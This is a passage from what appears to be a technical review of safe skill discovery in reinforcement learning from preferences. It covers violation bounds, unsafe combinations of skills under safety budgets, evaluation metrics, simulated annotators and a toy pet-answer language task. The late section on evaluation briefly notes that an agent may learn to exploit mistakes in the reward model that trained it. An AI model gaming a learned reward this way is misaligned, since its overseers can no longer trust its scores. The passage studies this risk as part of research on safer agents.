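Massiani and colleagues support this reasoning by proving that, for every task in their setting, some finite penalty for failure makes optimal behaviour safe from any state in the viability kernel. Nobody has to mark the irrecoverable states, because an optimal policy already accounts for the penalty they lead to.

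Thomas and colleagues calculate how large the penalty must be. In their analysis, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and loses C at every later step. If a violation follows at most H steps after the agent enters an irrecoverable state, it is enough that

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a single step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 if H is 10 and 1.73 if H is 100. The longer the delay, the more reward the agent can collect before the penalty arrives, and the more the discount shrinks the penalty. Both papers assume that an agent's actions have predictable effects.

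Learned skills aren't optimal in every state, so how well one skill takes over from another depends on which states its training data covered. Safe-VPL has an advantage here because its recordings include states reached by agents with other goals. When each goal's annotators judged different pairs, each Safe-CPL skill had labels for fewer of the states where another skill might leave the agent. Poor handovers may therefore also have contributed to Safe-CPL's higher cost in that setting.

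The experiments also give some direct evidence that skills stay safe when combined. Agents could switch skills at every step, yet neither method recorded any appreciable cost in Run or Circle, the two environments with walls. Circle is the better test because the highest-reward path crosses the walls, so a successful agent probably has to turn away from them repeatedly. Speed limits are a milder test, since an agent that exceeds one can slow down again. Lin and Brown don't compare the cost of individual skills with that of their combinations, so the results don't show how many violations come from switching.

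### Enforcing safety at the switch

Other researchers build safety into the switch or into the skill itself. Jiang and Clark (2026), in *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions*, study controllers that switch between several safe regions. A control barrier function defines each region and restricts the controller to actions that keep the system inside it. Jiang and Clark derive conditions under which the system stays in the safe region between switches and can't switch infinitely often in a finite time, and they provide algorithms that check these conditions before anyone uses the controller.

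*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives each skill a set of constraints that the agent must satisfy while the skill runs. As in Lin and Brown's method, the high-level policy can then focus on the task, but here explicit constraints protect the agent.

In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the high-level policy chooses intermediate goals for the low-level policy. It has its own safety term, and a learned cost model steers it towards goals well inside the safe area. A safe goal can still be a poor choice if it lies behind an obstacle that the low-level policy can't get around.

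All three approaches need something that crowd preferences don't directly supply, such as a formula for the safe region or a cost model. Lin and Brown's method works without either, but it has no check to catch a bad handover between skills.

### How many violations can imperfect skills cause?

For skills that fall short of optimal, Lin and Brown offer a bound. Let δ be a skill's utility gap, meaning the difference between the utility of the best possible policy for that z and the utility of the skill. If the agent uses at most m skills in an episode, they conclude that the expected number of violations is at most

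m × (largest δ) / K.

Each violation carries a penalty of K, so a skill with a gap of 20 and K = 10 can commit at most two violations. It reaches two only when violations account for the whole gap.

But a worse case exists, because a violation can also raise the annotator's personal reward and hide part of its own cost. Let R be the personal reward that a skill collects, R* the personal reward of the best policy, which is safe, and n the number of violations. The skill's utility is R − Kn, so its gap is R* − R + Kn. Rearranging gives

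n = (gap + R − R*) / K.

The original bound leaves out R − R*, the extra personal reward. It can therefore fail whenever unsafe behaviour pays.

Lin and Brown's figures for HalfCheetah show how much this matters. The agent trained on the task reward alone can stand in for a very bad skill, since the new tasks are the same as the annotators' goals. It earned 5,166 and committed 696 violations, for a utility of 5,166 − 6,963 = −1,797. The oracle earned 2,689 with no violations. If the oracle is the best possible policy, the gap is about 4,485 and the bound allows 449 violations, but the agent committed 55% more. Adding the agent's extra personal reward of 2,478 to the gap and dividing by 10 gives the correct count of 696 violations.

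A safe policy better than the oracle may exist, but the bound could hold only if such a policy, without speeding, earned a reward of at least 5,166, nearly twice the oracle's.

A designer can correct the bound if they know g, the maximum personal reward that a violation can add on average. The number of violations per skill is then at most δ/(K − g). In the HalfCheetah example, g is about 3.6, so the divisor falls from K = 10 to 6.4. As g approaches K, the bound grows without limit.

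The bound has two further problems:

- It measures the gap with the learned reward but divides by the true penalty K, and comparisons don't reliably fix the scale of a learned reward. If a violation lowered the learned reward by 2 instead of 10, the same gap could hide five times as many violations.
- It grows with the number of skills used. An agent that switches at every step of a 1,000-step episode has m = 1,000, so with K = 10 even a gap of 1 per skill would allow 100 violations. Lin and Brown also don't explain how to measure the gap of a skill that runs for a single step from a state another skill has produced.

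### Less training, but little loss of safety

The bound suggests that poorly trained skills could be much more dangerous than good ones. But when Lin and Brown shortened the training of the low-level policy, the agents earned slightly less reward and were almost as safe as before.

This is consistent with the bound, even in its corrected form. The bound gives the most violations that a gap could include, but a skill can also fall short by moving slowly or missing its goal. The experiment suggests that these harmless failures caused most of the shortfall.

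Stable safety is more impressive in some environments than in others. In Ant and HalfCheetah, an agent that acts at random breaks the speed limit on fewer than one step per episode, so a clumsy skill is likely to be safe anyway. Random agents took 46 unsafe steps per episode in Run and 63 in both Circle and Swimmer, so stable safety there would be better evidence that the skills learn the shared rule early in training.

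Fewer or noisier labels, by contrast, mainly harmed safety, so a designer with a limited budget should probably spend it on better labels first, then on longer training of the low-level policy.

### When safety is a budget

The proof also requires that safety depend only on individual state-action pairs. Many real limits apply to totals instead, such as a worker's annual radiation dose or a driver's hours at the wheel. Lin and Brown show that skills that each respect such a limit can exceed it when combined.

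Their example has two steps, two skills and a budget of one violation. Skill A commits a violation at the first step, and skill B commits one at the second.

| First step | Second step | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 |
| B | B | 1 |
| A | B | 2 |
| B | A | 0 |

Skills A and B each stay within the budget when run throughout, but switching from A to B exceeds it. Switching from B to A avoids violations. The high-level policy receives only the task reward, so it can't distinguish the two switches by their safety. If violations save time, it will learn to switch from A to B.

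People may also disagree about the size of the budget. Lin and Brown consider a crowd whose members count violations the same way but tolerate different numbers of them. The members all agree that a trajectory is unsafe only if it exceeds the most permissive limit. If three groups accept at most 2, 5 and 10 violations, all three reject a trajectory with 11, but one accepts a trajectory with 8. A library learned from this crowd may therefore contain skills that most of its members consider unsafe.

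Unsafe actions can also differ in severity. An annotator may accept violations that carry only a small penalty to reach a personal goal. Lin and Brown expect their method to filter out only actions whose penalties are large enough that everyone rejects them.

### Running each skill for longer

One remedy for exceeded budgets is to make the agent switch skills less often. In the two-step example, an agent that must keep its first choice for both steps commits exactly one violation. Lin and Brown propose a fixed interval T′ between switches, from one step to the whole episode.

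A per-episode budget for safety violations is guaranteed to hold only if one skill runs for the whole episode. If every skill stays within a budget of b violations over an episode, an agent that runs k skills one after another can commit up to k × b. In an episode of 1,000 steps, an agent that switches skills every 100 steps could commit up to 10b violations. Even a single switch halfway through could lead to 2b violations, if the first skill commits all its violations in the first half of an episode and the second commits all of its violations in the second half.

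Committing to a skill for a fixed interval makes the agent less flexible. If the interval is a whole episode, the agent can't combine skills, so it can solve only tasks that a single skill already solves. With shorter intervals it can combine them, but it reacts slowly. For example, a car that has committed to overtaking for the next hundred steps can't switch to a braking skill when the traffic ahead stops, so its safety depends entirely on how well the overtaking skill handles the situation. However, switching less often means fewer chances of a bad handover between skills.

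Longer skills require a different way of training the high-level policy. If the agent can practise, it stores a record of each interval containing the starting state, the chosen z, the total reward and the final state. The high-level policy then learns which z leads to the most reward over an interval.

Recorded data are harder to use because they contain actions but no values of z. Lin and Brown suggest training a second encoder to find, for each recorded stretch, the z that makes the recorded actions most probable under the frozen low-level policy. This could work poorly for stretches that no skill resembles, such as the reckless driving that the skills are supposed to leave out.

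Wang and colleagues' kitchen robot solved tasks with skills that last ten actions, but that experiment had no safety budget. Lin and Brown report no results with longer skills, so it is unclear how much task reward their agents would lose by switching less often.

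## How is skill quality measured, and do the tests carry over to real use?

Researchers judge a skill library by the finished agent's safety cost, how varied the skills are, how well they match what annotators want, and how useful they are on new tasks. A library can do well on one measure and badly on another. The tests depend heavily on simulated annotators, so good scores don't guarantee that a method would work with real people.

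### Variety, agreement, safety and usefulness

| Quality | Typical measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of places | Number of map squares that the skills visit at least once | What the agent does there |
| Variety of behaviour | Precision and recall over named categories | How carefully the agent performs each behaviour |
| Agreement with annotators | Average score under the simulated annotator's reward | How much of the score comes from safety |
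| Safety | Unsafe steps per episode, or the share of visited squares that are safe | How serious each violation is |
| Usefulness | Reward on a new task | Safety, unless the reward includes it |

Coverage depends on the size of the squares. Hussonnois and colleagues use squares with sides of 0.1 to test Human-aligned Skill Discovery, while *COLLIE* uses sides of 1, so their counts aren't comparable. Each square also counts only once, so a library in which one skill out of a thousand crosses a hazard gets the same coverage score as one in which all thousand cross it at the same place. Safety cost would distinguish the two libraries because it counts every unsafe step.

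For named categories, precision is the share of skills that perform a wanted behaviour, and recall is the share of wanted behaviours that the skills cover. If a user wants four behaviours, including running forwards, and all 1,000 skills run forwards, precision is 100% but recall is 25%. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.4 here.

Hussonnois and colleagues also measure hypervolume, which combines coverage and agreement. Suppose one setting of α gives a coverage of 0.9 and an agreement of 0.4, and another gives 0.6 and 0.8. Each setting defines a rectangle with one corner at zero, and the hypervolume is the area they cover together, here 0.60. Adding a dangerous setting with a coverage of 1.0 and an agreement of 0.2 would raise it to 0.62. Hypervolume therefore measures whether a library offers good trade-offs, but it doesn't penalise the library for containing dangerous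 ones.

Rankings can also hide important differences. In the navigation test with random goals, Hussonnois and colleagues add each method's rank for goals reached to its rank for safety cost. LSD and the version of SMERL with a learned reward tie, even though LSD has three times the safety cost and SMERL misses almost a third of the goals. A designer who cares mainly about safety would probably prefer SMERL.

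### Average skills and best skills

How useful skills appear depends on how much training the test allows. A test without training can evaluate a random skill or the best one in the library, and this choice can greatly change how two methods compare. In *COLLIE*'s northern ant task, the average METRA skill scored almost 3,000 points less than the average COLLIE skill, but the best METRA skill scored 1,249, only about 200 points less than COLLIE's best.

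The best score shows that a library contains a good skill, but not that an agent would choose it. A designer who could find the best skill might therefore be satisfied with either library. However, the task reward in this test penalised unsafe steps, which helps identify the safe skills. With a reward that ignored safety, the same search might pick a skill that goes straight through the forbidden area.

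*COLLIE* also trained a high-level policy to choose among frozen skills so that HalfCheetah could reach a goal. The reward for this task also included a safety penalty, which applied when HalfCheetah flipped over. COLLIE's skills scored 45 on average, compared with 47 for the oracle and 33 for the best alternative. These differences are uncertain because most standard deviations were between 16 and 45.

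Lin and Brown's tests and the navigation test by Hussonnois and colleagues are more relevant to reusable safety, because their high-level policies received no information about hazards. Fine-tuning tests measure something different, because the skills themselves can change.

### Probability of improvement

Hussonnois and colleagues compare Semantically Relevant Skill Discovery with other methods by its probability of improvement, a measure from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021). For each task, they pair every score of the first method with every score of the second and calculate the share of pairs in which the first method scores better, counting a tie as half a win. The probability of improvement is the average of these shares over all tasks.

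For example, suppose method A scores 10, 20 and 30 on one task, and method B scores 15 each time. A wins two-thirds of the pairs. If A wins every pair on a second task, its probability of improvement is 83%.

This measure works well when tasks have different reward scales, because one task with very large rewards can't dominate the average. But it doesn't reflect how much a method wins or loses by. A method that wins nine tasks by one point and loses the tenth by 1,000 has a probability of improvement of 90%. If the scores measured safety, the loss on the tenth task could be a serious failure.

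Hussonnois and colleagues call an improvement statistically significant if the confidence interval for the probability lies entirely above 50%. With enough data, a probability of 55% could pass this test, although the better method would still lose 45% of the pairs. They apply a stricter threshold of 75% to one component of their method.

After fine-tuning, each method has 50 scores per task, from five training runs evaluated ten times each. Repeating the evaluation shows how much one agent's performance varies, but gives little information about how another training run would turn out. If the confidence intervals treat all 50 scores as independent, they are too narrow.

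### What normalised scores and averages can hide

In Reach, Safe-VPL took 83% fewer unsafe steps than the agent trained on the task reward alone (a normalised cost of 0.166), but still about four times as many as the oracle (0.4 per episode against 0.1). These averages don't show how many episodes were unsafe, because 0.4 could mean that 40% of episodes contain one unsafe step or that 4% contain ten.

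Normalised costs can be hard to compare even within one environment. In Run, the task-only agent averaged 67.4 unsafe steps per episode when it learned from recordings and 26.0 when it practised the task. An agent with one unsafe step per episode would therefore have a normalised cost of 0.015 in the first setting and 0.038 in the second.

Normalised reward can be misleading too. In Run, the random policy earned −151.7 and the oracle earned 94.7, so an agent with a reward of zero would have a normalised reward of 0.62. Safe-VPL's normalised reward of 0.95 corresponds to a raw reward of 82.1, or 87% of the oracle's.

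This matters for the claim that skills combine to solve new tasks. If the target speeds are spread evenly from 0 to 5, an agent that can move only at 0 or 5 would earn about 57% of the maximum, or about 0.84 on the normalised scale, so the 0.95 is weaker evidence than it looks. Safe-VPL's raw reward still suggests it could move at other speeds. However, the random policy's negative score is puzzling, because Lin and Brown's reward formula for Run can't produce negative numbers.

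Averages over tasks can also hide failures. In Ant, Safe-VPL averaged 0.6 unsafe steps per episode over 40 target directions. The average would be the same if the agent took 24 unsafe steps in one direction and none in the other 39. Lin and Brown's plots of individual tasks with imbalanced data show low costs throughout, but their tables give only averages.

### Three training runs

Lin and Brown train each agent three times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. In HalfCheetah with recorded data, Safe-CPL's normalised cost of 0.018 corresponds to 12.3 unsafe steps per episode, with a standard deviation of 12.2. Runs with 0, 12 and 25 unsafe steps would give roughly these figures, as would runs with 5, 5 and 26.

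With three runs, a standard 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the average. Safe-CPL's true average in HalfCheetah could therefore be as high as 43 unsafe steps. This estimate is rough because it assumes a normal distribution, and violations can't be negative. Five runs, the usual number in the other three papers, would make the interval half as wide for the same standard deviation.

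Three runs are also too few to detect occasional training failures. If a quarter of training runs produced a dangerous agent, all three runs would still produce safe agents 42% of the time. Someone who plans to deploy a single trained agent needs to know about such failures, even if the average result is good.

### Who supplied the labels

| Work | Main experiments | Trial with people |
|---|---|---|
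| Lin and Brown | Simulated annotators | None |
| Human-aligned Skill Discovery | Simulated annotators | 1,400 comparisons by the researchers |
| Semantically Relevant Skill Discovery | Simulated annotators | 400 category labels by the researchers |
| *COLLIE* | Simulated annotator | None in the main experiments |

Wang and colleagues also used simulated annotators in their kitchen experiment. Much of the evidence from real people concerns methods that learn a policy for a single task, such as those of Kazantzidis and colleagues, Gong and colleagues, and Muslimani and Taylor.

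Simulated annotators are useful because they can answer hundreds of thousands of questions and researchers can repeat the experiment exactly. But Lin and Brown use the same definition of "unsafe" for their annotators and their safety cost, so the experiments can show that an algorithm recovers a known rule from mixed preferences, but not that real people share such a rule. If the definition left out a hazard, the annotators would ignore it and the safety cost wouldn't count it. Lin and Brown acknowledge that it is still an open question whether real human judgements have the shared structure they assume.

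Some simulations include more realistic mistakes. *COLLIE* tested random labels near the edges of unsafe areas, where people are most likely to be unsure. Hussonnois and colleagues tested simulated annotators who gave too little weight to the beginning or end of a segment. But researchers still choose which mistakes to simulate, so they can miss the ones people actually make.

The main experiments in all four papers also ran in simulators, where long practice is easy to run and the software has the exact position of every hazard. Semantically Relevant Skill Discovery gives each robot two million practice steps, which would take a physical robot 28 hours at 20 steps per second. The simulated dog and ant in Human-aligned Skill Discovery practised for ten million steps, or 139 hours at the same rate. Training a physical robot would also require a reliable way to detect violations throughout.

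### What the trials with people tested

For Human-aligned Skill Discovery, the researchers acted as annotators, though they don't state how many took part. They compared 1,400 pairs of segments in an hour, or one pair every 2.6 seconds. They could work this fast because each segment appeared as a still picture of the agent's path through the navigation room.

The segments came from agents that the researchers had trained earlier. The researchers fitted a reward model to people's answers about these segments, then used it in place of a person while a new agent learned its skills. These skills had a similar hypervolume to those learned with the simulated annotator. The researchers warn that this procedure is noisier than asking people during training, because errors in the reward model carry over to the new agent.

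This trial shows that human answers can replace the formula in a simple task. It is weak evidence about ordinary annotators, because the researchers knew the task and had written the formula. Nobody judged the new agent's behaviour while it was learning, so the trial didn't test whether people would notice and correct new kinds of unsafe behaviour. A picture of a path makes it easy to see where an agent went, but it wouldn't show whether a robot arm had gripped something too hard.

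The trial of Semantically Relevant Skill Discovery was closer to real use because the researchers labelled the agent's behaviour during training and could add new categories as they went. But they were again familiar with the task, and they compared the resulting skills with the simulated version only by eye.

### Choosing between answers about pets

Lin and Brown also tested their approach on a simplified language task. The agent receives a request to talk about a kind of pet and must choose between two candidate answers. Each answer belongs to category A, B or C, which stand for different animals. In some pairs, one answer also contains harmful text, such as encouragement to abuse animals.

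The training data contained 5,000 comparisons from two simulated annotators. One supplied 80% of the data and ranked the categories A, B, C, while the other supplied 20% and ranked them C, B, A. Both always preferred a safe answer to a harmful one. The new tasks rewarded the rankings B, A, C and C, A, B, which neither annotator held, and their rewards did not account for harm.

| Agent | Task reward | Share of harmful choices |
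|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Reward combination, ω = 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| Skill combination | 0.75 | 0.00 |

A reward of 0.75 looks mediocre, but it is the most that a perfectly safe agent can expect if harmful text is equally likely to appear in the higher-ranked and lower-ranked answers. Half the test pairs contain two safe answers, so the agent can always choose the higher-ranked one and earn 1. In the other half, it must choose the safe answer, which is the higher-ranked one only half the time, so it earns 0.5 on average. The total is

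0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

An agent that always followed the task ranking would earn 1 and choose a harmful answer 25% of the time, close to what the task-only agent did.

For comparison, a safe agent that always followed the majority's ranking would average 0.50 over the two tasks. Lin and Brown report that reward combination with ω = 0.75 was safe but earned much less than their method. Combining skills therefore did more than copy the majority's ranking.

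But the test made combining skills easy. The two annotators' rankings are exact opposites, so for any two categories, one annotator prefers whichever category the new task rewards. The high-level policy only had to learn which annotator to follow for each pair. If both annotators had preferred A to B, the library would have contained no skill that chose B over A, and the agent would have failed on pairs of A and B in the task that ranks B first.

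The test is also weak evidence of how deployed language models would behave. The agent chooses once from a set of prewritten answers, at least one of which is always safe. A deployed model has to write its own answers, often over a long conversation, and may face users who want a harmful one. The harm in the test is an obvious addition to an otherwise normal sentence, whereas in real use it can depend on context. Because the test has only one step, it doesn't check whether handovers between skills go wrong. Lin and Brown call the test a proof of concept.

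### Scoring safety that nobody has written down

In a simulator, researchers can count safety violations because they wrote the rule that defines them. The method is meant for situations where nobody has written such a rule, so a designer using it wouldn't know what to count. Lin and Brown suggest collecting new preferences to evaluate the finished agent.

Using human evaluators would be better than scoring the agent with the reward model that trained it, since the agent may have learned to exploit that model's mistakes. Evaluation also needs far fewer labels than training. Gong and colleagues already used human evaluators this way.

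Preferences are relative, so an agent that people always prefer to a reckless one may still be dangerous. A better test would compare the agent with behaviour that people already accept, such as a careful human driver's. Evaluators should also judge safety separately, or a fast agent could win despite taking more risks.

Detecting a small difference in safety between two methods requires many judgements. If the true shares of safe drives were 87% for one method and 80% for the other, as in Gong and colleagues' intersection test, evaluators would need to judge about 440 drives per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

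Rare accidents are even harder to measure. If one episode in 1,000 contains a dangerous event, evaluators who watch 300 random episodes have a 74% chance of seeing none. They would need to watch about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Designers could find more failures by targeting likely problems, for example by testing skills far from the centre of the latent space, sudden switches between skills, and situations missing from the recordings. They would still need a random sample to estimate how often failures occur in normal use.

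New evaluators can also share the original annotators' blind spots. If neither group recognises a chemical hazard, for instance, the agent will pass no matter how many people evaluate it. Specialists could help catch such hazards, but new tasks can bring new ones, so some of this evaluation would have to be repeated for each task even if the skill library stayed the same.
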